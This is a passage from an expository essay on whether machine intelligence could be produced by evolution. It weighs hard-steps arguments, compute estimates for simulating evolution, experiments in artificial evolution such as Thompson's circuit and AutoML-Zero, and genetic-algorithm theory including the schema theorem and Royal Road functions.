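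We know of no other animal that independently reached human-level intelligence. The brains of octopuses or crows may work in a way that can't be extended much further, just as a chess program can beat every human player without being a step towards general intelligence. But the absence of rivals may be weak evidence, because the first species to reach our level may usually prevent a second. People have driven many species to extinction and occupy the niche of dominant tool-user.

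*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how a very unlikely step could separate human intelligence from that of chimpanzees. In its model, intelligence has an easy module, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard module, which contains most of the complexity. Our ancestors had a crude substitute for the hard module, and the easy one evolved to work with it. The hard module then appeared by sheer luck and replaced the substitute. If this is what happened, the intelligence of other animals shows only that the easy module is easy to evolve. The model is speculative, but the evidence from convergence can't rule it out.

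### Hard steps

The dates of events in Earth's history provide another kind of evidence. Life took roughly 4 billion years to produce a technological civilisation, and the Earth will support life for about 5.5 billion years in total. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the similarity of these two times suggests intelligence is rare. (He used the Sun's full lifetime of 10 billion years, since later estimates of how long the Earth will remain habitable did not yet exist.)

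Biology determines how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, and the physics of the Sun determines how much time is available. Carter saw no reason to expect these times to be close, so the typical time for intelligence is probably either much shorter or much longer than the time available. If it were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth, so he concluded that it is much longer. If so, intelligence never evolves on most planets, and where it does, it evolves by luck and often rather late.

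Carter explained this by *hard steps*. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to occur in the time available. The origin of life and the origin of complex cells are typical candidates.

The economist Robin Hanson explained the mathematics with locks. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everybody fails, and you hear only about the successes. In one successful run, the times might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks are still recognisable. The other three took about the same time, as would a lock with an expected time of a million years, because anyone who spent much longer on any of them didn't finish.

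Evolution's hard steps should therefore also be roughly evenly spaced, and the time left over at the end should be about as long as the gap between two of them. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Among planets that succeed within a total time *T*, a fraction (*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup> will have finished by *t*. People appeared about four fifths of the way through, so one can work out how unusual that is:

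| Number of hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

The figure for seven steps matches the one Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson's simulations. If our evolution had needed a hundred hard steps, we would almost certainly have appeared just before Earth became uninhabitable. Shulman puts the number of hard steps between zero and seven, with probably no more than one since the first primates.

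A small number of hard steps is better news for engineers than a large number, especially if the steps came early, because writing a program doesn't require reinventing developments such as multicellular life. But the calculation limits only the number of steps, and even a single one could be as improbable as Hard Intelligence requires. That step could also have occurred early without leaving a visible sign, for example if one lineage evolved, by chance, neural wiring that works well at larger sizes.

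Several assumptions could also be wrong. Carter's model treats each step as permanent, but an asteroid might wipe out every species that carried an innovation. Some planets may reach a dead end, where a poor type of nervous system evolves quickly and occupies the niches that a better one would have needed. Dead ends would make intelligence rarer without changing when the steps occur on planets where it does evolve, so we couldn't detect their effect from the dates on Earth.

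The Sun itself is slightly puzzling on this model. Smaller stars last longer and are more common, and with several hard steps extra time makes a large difference. With four steps, the number assumed in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), a planet with twice as much time has sixteen times the chance of success. Most civilisations should then live around stars smaller than ours. The paper reports that hard steps greatly reduce our chance of orbiting a yellow star, unless planets that always keep the same side towards their star are uninhabitable. (Planets that orbit close to small stars often do this.)

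### A challenge from the history of the Earth

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Daniel Mills, a geobiologist, and three colleagues propose one in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024): for most of its history, the Earth had too little oxygen for humans.

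The highest permanent human settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level of oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need less, but there probably wasn't enough oxygen even for them until about 2.2 billion years ago. Evolution may therefore have produced each new form of life quickly once the environment permitted it, so a late arrival doesn't have to mean that the form was improbable.

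Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They concede that these are fairly evenly spaced in time, as the model predicts. But a step can look unique because the other examples have disappeared. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic machinery by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and many biologists thought this had happened only once. Then researchers found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had evolved and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have learned of them.

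The first success can also prevent others. Early photosynthesisers may have outcompeted any newcomers before the newcomers' chemistry had time to improve. Life also filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which it had begun. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives before *Homo sapiens* drove the others to extinction.

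Shulman and Bostrom had considered delays such as the wait for oxygen, and observed that they leave less time for hard steps and so tighten the limit on how many there could be. Mills and colleagues show that delays also weaken Carter's reason for believing in hard steps at all. If human evolution could effectively begin only 400 million years ago, our late arrival is no longer evidence against evolution being easy.

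It doesn't count in favour of it either, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter's model. Their alternative depends on oxygen accumulating reliably once photosynthesis exists, and on some planets it may never do so. They expect telescopes to help decide the matter, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps, and rare if photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was a hard step.

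The premise that intelligence was "not hard" to evolve has strong support from the self-indication assumption (SIA), for those who accept it, but only moderate support from the biological evidence. Even if the premise is true, evolving machine intelligence would still require enough computation to run the search.

### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would take to simulate every nervous system that has ever existed. They started with insects, which make up much of the animal life on land. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. A fruit fly has about 10<sup>5</sup> neurons, more than most small insects have, so 10<sup>24</sup> insect neurons is a generous total. Multiplying by ten to allow for every other animal gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. Our ancestors hardly affect the total, because fewer than 10 million people were alive at any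 time before agriculture, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them.

Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation must run 10<sup>9</sup> times faster than life. The computing speed it needs, in operations per second (FLOPS), is

10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>9</sup> × FLOPS per neuron = 10<sup>34</sup> × FLOPS per neuron

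The last factor depends on how much detail a simulated neuron needs, which nobody knows. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so multiplying the speed by that gives the total number of operations (FLOP).

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons, at its cheapest | 1 | 10<sup>34</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
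| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
| Detailed model with many compartments | about 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>44</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a thousand times too small. It would mean simulating each neuron with only one operation every seventeen minutes.

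Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a century of hardware progress would not be enough, and the correction makes that conclusion more consistent with their figures. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would make computers about 10<sup>15</sup> times as powerful, which would almost exactly reach 10<sup>31</sup>. Reaching 10<sup>34</sup>, the corrected lower figure, would take about 120 years.

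Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. She assumed that our average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's and that about 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second. Over a billion years, which she rounded to 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, that comes to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Her 10<sup>25</sup> is a number of operations per second, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's is a number of neurons, so the two agree only if each neuron requires about one operation per second. Her estimate is therefore close to the bottom of their corrected range, with a factor of three difference due to rounding.

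A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would be larger than published estimates for the biggest language models of 2025, and Cotra's figure equals a hundred trillion such runs. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that her other methods gave at least even odds that the computation for transformative AI would be affordable by 2060, while the estimate from evolution did not reach even odds until about 2090.

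The evolutionary figure, often treated as an upper limit on the computation needed for machine intelligence, may be too low. Nuño Sempere argues in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that a simulation would have to include the environments in which animals evolved as well as their neurons. Other critics estimate that simulating the whole Earth would take 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, based on thermodynamics, or 10<sup>60</sup> if the simulation includes every molecule.

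Shulman and Bostrom had anticipated this objection and doubted that a close copy of nature is the best environment for evolving intelligence. Designers could build a simpler world that rewards abstract reasoning and leaves out most of the physics. Robots evolving in the real world would need no simulated physics, but they would have to live in real time, so important stages might take millions of years.

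The selection effect also matters here. If only one life-bearing planet in a million produces intelligence, an engineer who reran Earth's history with different luck should expect to need about a million attempts. That would raise Cotra's figure to 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. Under Hard Intelligence, no conceivable computer would be enough.

### What an engineer could save

On the other hand, evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of its selection acted on other traits. An engineer who has electricity does not need to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell, or repeat the selection by which immune systems and parasites have adapted to each other for as long as both have existed. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring, because evolution has no way to use earlier failures to avoid them.

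Natural selection often works against intelligence too. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from its capacity to learn. Engineers could remove these disadvantages, make the tests gradually harder, and change the settings when a population got stuck. Testing whether a program can solve a problem may also take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life.

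Shulman and Bostrom think that these savings could plausibly remove many orders of magnitude from the cost, but say that for all anyone knows the number could be 5, 10 or 25. Applied to the cheapest row of the table, those savings leave very different bills:

| Orders of magnitude saved | FLOP remaining |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> |
| 10 | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 25 | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

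The first would take three billion training runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The last would have taken the supercomputer of 2012 three seconds, which is not credible. To bring the lowest estimate down to a single run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, engineers would need to cut the computation by between 14 and 15 orders of magnitude, or by 24 or 25 with detailed neurons. The "several" orders of magnitude that Clune predicts would not be enough in either case.

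A better estimate would require knowing how much of natural selection contributed to intelligence, and which features of animals and their surroundings an engineer could leave out and still get intelligence. We can't learn this from Earth's history, because it is a single run in which everything happened together. Biologists can't rerun it without parasites or predators to see whether intelligence still evolves. Researchers can do that kind of experiment only with artificial evolution, by building worlds with different things left out and seeing what evolves.

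## What artificial evolution has built without a plan

Artificial evolution hasn't produced anything close to general intelligence, so its record is mainly evidence about a more modest claim, that selection makes things planners would not. The most informative cases are those where people can compare the evolved design with a human one or explain why nobody could have planned it. A strange appearance doesn't prove the claim, because engineers may have had good reasons to avoid a strange design.

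### A circuit without a clock

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit directly on a chip to tell apart two tones, of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used 100 of its cells and allowed no clock and no outside components. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, so the cells had to distinguish periods up to about a hundred thousand times longer than their delays, which many people thought would be impossible.

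Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set what every cell did and which neighbours it took input from. To score a string, a computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. None of the first 50 random circuits showed any ability at the task. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone.

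Thompson then checked which cells he could hold at a constant value without affecting the circuit, and found that it needed only 32 of them. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed their values. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers treat logic gates as on-off switches and avoid arrangements in which the gates behave otherwise, but the evolved circuit used them as analogue components.

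Thompson explained why people would not have planned this. To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Nobody can work that way, so engineers divide a system into modules, restrict how the modules interact and often add a clock. Evolution needed none of these restrictions because the computer tested every change on the physical chip. Thompson thought a human designer would have used much more silicon, but he had no human-designed circuit built under the same limits to compare, and he allowed that a genius might prove him wrong.

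The lack of restrictions also made the circuit fragile. It worked perfectly over the range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved, but not when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he loaded the same design onto another region of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. A different member of the final population worked almost perfectly there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson did not try a second chip in this experiment, but he worried that the circuit might depend on the quirks of the first. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, each at a different temperature.

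### Simulated bodies and brains

In his 1994 system, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control systems of simulated animals together. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* lists the behaviours he selected for as swimming, walking, jumping, following, and competing for control of a green cube. He scored swimming and walking by speed, and jumping by height. Each creature was a set of rigid blocks with movable joints. Its genome was a network of nodes, each describing a block and the control circuit inside it, so a mutation that duplicated a limb also duplicated the circuit that moved it.

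Separate runs produced very different solutions. Some creatures paddled with flippers and others swam like snakes. On land, some crawled like inchworms, while others rocked forward by waving a limb in the air. Sims thought people would have found some of these movements difficult to invent. He had no human designs to compare them with, and the creatures he showed came from the best of many runs.

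Sims had also supplied useful parts. The units in the control circuits could perform 23 kinds of function, including oscillators that produce a rhythm without any input, which is much of what a swimmer needs. The physics had to be accurate because creatures would evolve to exploit any error in it. Sims also let the walkers collapse before he started timing them, so that they could not score by falling over.

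### An antenna for NASA

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission provides a comparison between an evolved design and a professional human one. The mission needed antennas for three satellites that were each about half a metre across. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, evolved short programs for making wire antennas. One command added a piece of wire, and the others changed the direction of the next piece. Each program built one arm, and three rotated copies completed the antenna.

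A simulator calculated how much signal the antenna would reflect back down its feed line and how strong the signal would be at each angle. The fitness function penalised reflection and weak signals, with an extra penalty for each direction in which the signal fell below the minimum. The program also tested each design several times with small random errors in the wires and kept the worst score, so designs had to tolerate imprecise manufacturing. Thompson's plan to use ten chips relied on the same idea.

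The first evolved antenna met the mission's requirements, but during its flight tests the mission moved to a much lower orbit and now needed some signal directly overhead. Linden, Hornby and colleagues switched to a single arm because an antenna with four symmetrical arms has no signal there. They ruled out branches, which had been hard to build precisely, and changed the fitness function to favour an even signal all round, because the satellites would spin. They had a new antenna within a month, and it launched in March 2006. They describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

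The mission had also hired a contractor at New Mexico State University, who used conventional methods to design an antenna of four spiralling wires. Each satellite carried two antennas. On a mock-up, two of the contractor's antennas reached 38 per cent efficiency, one of each kind reached 80 per cent, and two evolved ones reached 93 per cent. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's.

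This is good evidence that evolution can beat competent engineers at a practical task. But the comparison comes from the team that evolved the winning antenna, and the contractor had aimed for a particularly strong signal near the horizon, which the mission had listed as desirable. Lohn and colleagues thought expert designers would probably not have produced anything like their first antenna. However, experience with wire antennas had led them to choose that type before evolution began, and when the orbit changed, it was people who realised that four arms would no longer work.

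### Sorting networks and their parasites

It was harder for artificial evolution to compete with human designs for sorting networks, which mathematicians had already studied for years. A *sorting network* is a fixed series of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. Three numbers can be sorted by comparing the first with the second, the second with the third, and then the first with the second again. For 16 numbers, the best known network in 1962 needed 65 comparisons, and some people thought nobody could improve on it. By 1969, hand-designed networks needed only 60.

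Hillis (1990) tried to match this by evolution in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. Each genome carried two versions of a list of 60 comparisons. Where the versions agreed, the network included the comparison once, and where they differed, it included both. Networks could therefore start long and become shorter as the two versions converged. A network's score was the percentage of test cases it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population bred with mates nearby on a grid.

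The best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the one from 1962. Populations tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, and most of the tests became too easy to show which networks were better. Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each group of 10 to 20 test cases scored a point for every case that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort, so he called these groups parasites. When many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it multiplied, and the networks had to change. This brought the best result down to 61 comparisons, one more than the best hand-made network.

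Hillis's choices largely determined how well evolution could do. He set the minimum length at 60 comparisons to match the record, so the system could beat it only if some comparisons turned out to be unnecessary. He also started every network with the same 32 comparisons as most of the best known networks, so evolution had to find only about half of the comparisons. He did not plan the tests, which the parasites supplied as the networks changed.

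### Rewarding the steps towards a complex function

In their 2003 study *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues varied which steps towards a difficult goal earned a reward. They used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for space and processing time. People wrote the first program, which could only copy itself. Of its 50 instructions, 35 were blanks.

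A program that performed a logical operation on two strings of bits received extra processing time, so it could copy itself faster. The hardest operation, called EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the two strings match. The only logical instruction available was "not and", which outputs a 0 only when both inputs are 1. EQU requires at least five uses of this instruction, combined in the right way, so no single mutation of the first program could produce EQU.

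The researchers rewarded nine operations in proportion to their difficulty. An operation that needed *n* uses of "not and" multiplied a program's speed by 2<sup>*n*</sup>, so the simplest doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. They then changed the rewards while keeping the other conditions the same:

| Operations that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
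| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row tried more programs on average, about 21 million different ones compared with 12 million when every operation earned a reward. They failed because selection did not preserve the simpler operations from which EQU could have evolved.

Someone who wants to evolve intelligence can cite the first two rows. Random copying errors and selection produced EQU, a function that depended on dozens of instructions, without anyone specifying how to build it. EQU evolved in some populations whichever one or two rewards for simpler operations were missing, so no particular simpler operation was essential. A planner would also be unlikely to choose the routes that evolution took. In one population, a mutation destroyed a simpler operation and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next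 mutation in that line produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

Critics of that plan can point to the last row. The populations reached EQU only when people had rewarded simpler operations, and people could rank those operations because they already understood the problem. They understood it well enough to write a 19-instruction program that performed EQU, while the evolved programs typically used 28. The last row also illustrates the problem in Clune's example of selecting bacteria by IQ test, where no candidate does well enough for the test to guide selection.

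Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck", and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good answer for biology, where the environment may provide the steps, but someone who wants to evolve intelligence has to build an environment that provides them, without knowing what they are. The experiment suggests that a few missing steps would not matter much. It doesn't show how many would be too many, because the researchers removed only one, two or all of the eight rewards for simpler functions.

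Coevolution might supply some of the missing steps, as Hillis's parasites did. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes a later Avida experiment in which parasites infect a host program by performing the same logical operation as it does, then take some of its processing time. The paper's title is its main conclusion, although people still chose the list of operations.

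### Evolving a way to learn

The case closest to machine intelligence is an attempt to evolve the learning algorithm itself, the second of Clune's three pillars. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) represented a learning algorithm as a program with three parts. The first sets up the memory, the second makes a prediction, and the third can change the memory after the program receives the right answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations, mostly ones people learn by the end of high school. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and concepts from machine learning. A program's score was its typical accuracy on several small learning tasks.

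At each step, the search picked ten programs at random, copied the best one with a random change, and deleted the oldest program in the population. The researchers also tried generating programs at random. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one in ten million of these random programs did better than the standard method. Evolution was about five times as efficient on that task, and its lead grew on harder problems, so its results depended on selection as well as on the number of programs tried.

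In one experiment, evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network and the backpropagation code that trains it by gradient descent. This is the result people usually mention, but it also had the most help. The examples came from another neural network, the search could use only the operations such networks need, and the researchers had fixed the length of each part of the program to suit a known solution.

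They removed most of this help in the main experiment. Starting with empty programs and a choice of up to 58 operations for each part, they evolved algorithms that sort small photographs into two classes. The best one reached 84.06 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 82.22 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network whose settings the researchers had tuned with an equal amount of computing. It also beat that network on three other sets of images. Its techniques included adding noise to its input, multiplying parts of the input together and combining the weights from all stages of training. Specialists already knew similar techniques, but nobody had put them in the program.

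The hand-designed network was a modest baseline. The best image classifiers of the time used convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image, and the search space could not represent it. Every program also had to process one example at a time, and evolution had to find each layer of a network separately because the language had no loops. People then spent a lot of time interpreting the evolved code and preparing it for new tasks.

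A less familiar adaptation appeared when the images belonged to ten classes instead of two. Of the 30 runs, 24 evolved a rule that set the size of the learning steps from the average of the network's weights, while none of the 30 comparison runs did. Real and colleagues could not explain why this helped, but they could reproduce it, whereas Thompson could not promise that his circuit would work on another chip. The open search for ways to learn kept arriving at gradient descent. This supports the idea that selection can find good learning methods, but not that selection would be better than gradient descent at the learning itself.

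### What people had chosen

The table compares the size and results of the experiments.

| Case | Population | Length of run | Result | Human design for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | 50 | 5,000 generations, two to three weeks | Tells the tones apart with 32 cells | None under the same limits |
| Virtual creatures | Usually 300 | 50 to 100 generations | Varied ways of swimming and walking | None |
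| ST5 antenna | 200 in the first version | At most 100 generations in the first version | 93% efficiency for two of the final version | 38% for two of the contractor's |
| Hillis's networks | 65,536 | Up to 5,000 generations without parasites, and tens of thousands with them | 65 comparisons, or 61 with parasites | 60 comparisons |
| EQU in Avida | 3,600 | About 16,000 generations of the first program | 23 of 50 populations with all rewards | A 19-instruction program |
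| AutoML-Zero, main experiment | 100 to 1,000 in each of 10,000 processes | About five days | 84.06% accuracy | 82.22% for a two-layer network |

The evolved antenna clearly outperformed the human-designed one. Evolution also outperformed the two-layer network, although that was far from the best that people could build. Evolved sorting networks were slightly worse than human designs, which people had been improving for years. The results support the claim that selection finds designs people would be unlikely to plan, but Thompson's circuit is the only one with a good argument that people *could not* have planned it.

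People designed all of these searches. They decided what a candidate could be made of and how to score it, and often had to revise those decisions. Thompson's first attempts failed because his score only registered whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements didn't raise it. He then had to adjust the new score to stop the population from settling on circuits that merely passed the input through. Designing a search takes less knowledge than designing the product, but it depends on knowing what counts as progress and being able to measure it quickly. Thompson could measure a circuit in five seconds, and Real and colleagues could test thousands of programs a second on each processor, but nobody has a comparably quick test for progress towards general intelligence.

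Each product is also narrow. When the satellites' orbit changed, the engineers had to evolve another antenna, and when Sims put a swimming snake on land, it needed further evolution to crawl. The AutoML-Zero algorithm is the most flexible, since it can learn from new sets of images, but it still only sorts images into classes. A generally intelligent system would have to cope with new kinds of task without another evolutionary search, and none of these can.

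## Why artificial evolution stalls, and attempts to keep it going

Runs of artificial evolution usually improve quickly and then level off. Hillis's sorting networks stopped improving after a few hundred generations, and very effective killers ended evolution in some of Channon's simulated worlds. Tierra, a virtual computer from the early 1990s on which self-copying programs competed for resources, did better at first. In several runs, some programs became parasites on others, and their hosts then evolved immunity. But Tierra and similar systems struggled to keep producing anything new, while life on Earth has done so for billions of years. Researchers have blamed fitness functions that lead into dead ends, simulated worlds that run out of challenges, and crossover, which may not work as its inventors expected.

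### What crossover was supposed to do

Holland's explanation of why genetic algorithms work relies on *schemas*, patterns with some bits fixed and the rest free. The pattern 11??????, for example, covers every eight-bit string that begins with two ones. A string belongs to many schemas at once, so its score provides a little evidence about all of them. According to the *building-block hypothesis*, a genetic algorithm finds short schemas with above-average scores and uses crossover to join them into longer and better ones.

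Holland supported this with the schema theorem. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, gives a version that also allows for mutation:

E[*m*(*H*, *t* + 1)] ≥ *m*(*H*, *t*) × *f*(*H*, *t*)/*F*(*t*) × (1 − *p<sub>c</sub>* × *d*(*H*)/(*L* − 1)) × (1 − *p<sub>m</sub>*)<sup>*o*(*H*)</sup>

The left side is the expected number of strings that match schema *H* in the next generation. On the right, *m*(*H*, *t*) is the number that match it now, *f*(*H*, *t*) is their average score, and *F*(*t*) is the average score of the whole population. The last two factors account for the chance that crossover or mutation breaks the schema. Crossover happens with probability *p<sub>c</sub>* and can break the schema only if it cuts between the first and last fixed bits, which are *d*(*H*) places apart in a string of length *L*. Mutation flips each bit with probability *p<sub>m</sub>* and breaks the schema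 if it flips any of the *o*(*H*) fixed bits.

Mitchell's four strings of eight bits, which had an average score of 3, show how this works. With a crossover rate of 0.7 and a mutation rate of 0.001, two of their schemas compare as follows:

| Schema | Matching strings | Their average score | Distance between fixed bits | Expected matches in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ?????11? | A and B | 4 | 1 | at least 2.4 |
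| 1?????1? | B | 6 | 6 | at least 0.8 |

The second schema has the higher score, but its fixed bits are so far apart that crossover will often separate them. The theorem therefore guarantees growth only for the first.

White notes that the theorem doesn't directly support the building-block hypothesis, because it doesn't describe how crossover assembles the blocks into a solution. It accounts only for the schemas that crossover destroys, and it covers only one generation. Later versions also include the schemas that crossover creates. In the version in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, short schemas have no general advantage, and long ones are favoured when crossover creates more schemas than it destroys. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) argues that the hypothesis also requires problems to contain many good short schemas, and that its supporters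 had defended this assumption with metaphysics and appeals to authority.

### The Royal Road experiments

In 1992 Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed to study the question on artificial landscapes with carefully chosen features. The simplest Royal Road function divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight and gives 8 points for each block that is all ones, and nothing for an incomplete block. This should have been ideal for crossover, which can combine blocks from both parents.

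They compared the genetic algorithm with three hill climbers, which change a single string one bit at a time. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, report the average number of strings each method had to score before it found the best one, over 200 runs:

| Method | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climber | 6,179 |
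| Two other hill climbers | No solution within 256,000 |

The successful hill climber, which uses random mutation, flips a random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the other two move only when the score rises. Most flips on this landscape leave the score unchanged, so those two stop almost at once, while the random-mutation climber keeps accepting flips until it happens to complete a block. It then keeps that block, because any flip that breaks it lowers the score.

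The genetic algorithm suffered from *hitchhiking*. The first string to complete a block scored much better than the rest, so its copies soon filled the population. The copies also carried the zeros in its other blocks, so the population lost the variety it needed to complete those blocks.

Mitchell and her colleagues also calculated how fast an ideal genetic algorithm could be. The hill climber needs about 301 flips to complete one block. Once it has some blocks, it wastes flips on testing them, so the expected total is

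301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549

The idealised algorithm draws a new random string each time and immediately copies any finished block into a saved string. It needs only about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700 evaluations. The real genetic algorithm took almost ninety times as many. Nobody could use the idealised version in practice, because they would have to specify the blocks in advance, but it shows that joining blocks can save many evaluations if the population keeps supplying fresh samples of all of them.

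That gives some conditions for a genetic algorithm to outperform other search methods. The population must be large, and selection must be strong enough to keep good blocks but weak enough to prevent hitchhiking. Crossover must join blocks faster than the search discovers them, and the string must be long enough for the speedup to matter. These conditions partly conflict, since more mutation supplies variety but also breaks finished blocks.

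Mitchell and her colleagues then tried a 128-bit version that gave only a small bonus for each new level of combination, so that no early discovery could take over the population. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber found their first block about equally fast, but the genetic algorithm was much faster at joining two blocks and then four, and it reached four about twice as often. Neither method joined eight within a million evaluations.

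### Where crossover makes a large difference

Mathematicians have since proved that crossover can make some problems much faster to solve. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) surveys these proofs, beginning with Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener's "real royal road" functions. A string of bits scores higher for having more ones, and for having them in longer blocks, until two thirds of its bits are ones. With more ones than that, it scores zero unless every bit is a one. With nine bits, a population can reach 111111000 and 000111111. Cutting both at the same point in the middle third and joining the start of the first to the end of the second produces 111111111. A genetic algorithm with crossover solves the problem in time at most roughly proportional to the fourth power of the string's length. Algorithms with only ordinary mutation almost always need exponential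 time, because they have to change a third of the string in one step.

The proof depends on a rule that discards duplicates first, so that both kinds of parent remain in the population. It also doesn't vindicate Holland's hypothesis. *Standard Steady State Genetic Algorithms Can Hillclimb Faster than Mutation-only Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017) notes that these functions do not resemble the schema structures the hypothesis requires.

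Another problem, Jump, puts a valley of adjustable width *k* just below the peak. Suppose strings have 100 bits and the population is stuck at 96 ones. To reach the peak, mutation has to flip exactly the four remaining zeros, and the chance of that is about one in 260 million. But if two parents have their zeros in different places, they differ in eight bits, and a crossover that takes each bit from either parent at random has a one in 256 chance of getting all eight right.

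Such different parents are hard to get. For a long time, researchers could prove the full advantage only for algorithms that hardly ever used crossover, because they feared it would destroy the variety that mutation had built up. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026) reports that the gain proven in earlier work at ordinary crossover rates is only about a factor of *n*, the length of the string. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024) made partial progress by proving that the population becomes almost as varied as it can be in a slightly modified algorithm with a large population and moderately frequent crossover.

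Crossover gives only a small gain when fitness is simply the number of ones in a bit string. The 2018 survey reports that it doubles the speed of very small populations if selection discards duplicates first, and makes them a third faster if selection breaks ties at random. MacKay's larger gain assumed a population big enough to retain all the correct bits. In each case, crossover helps only to the extent that the parents differ.

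### Separate populations

One way to preserve differences is to split the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. The survey describes a problem designed to show the benefit. A string earns points for the run of identical bits at its start, whether they are ones or zeros, but zeros stop counting after a certain length. A population that has collected zeros then gets stuck, because it would have to flip them all at once to switch to ones. Each string has several blocks in a row, with the same choice between ones and zeros in each.

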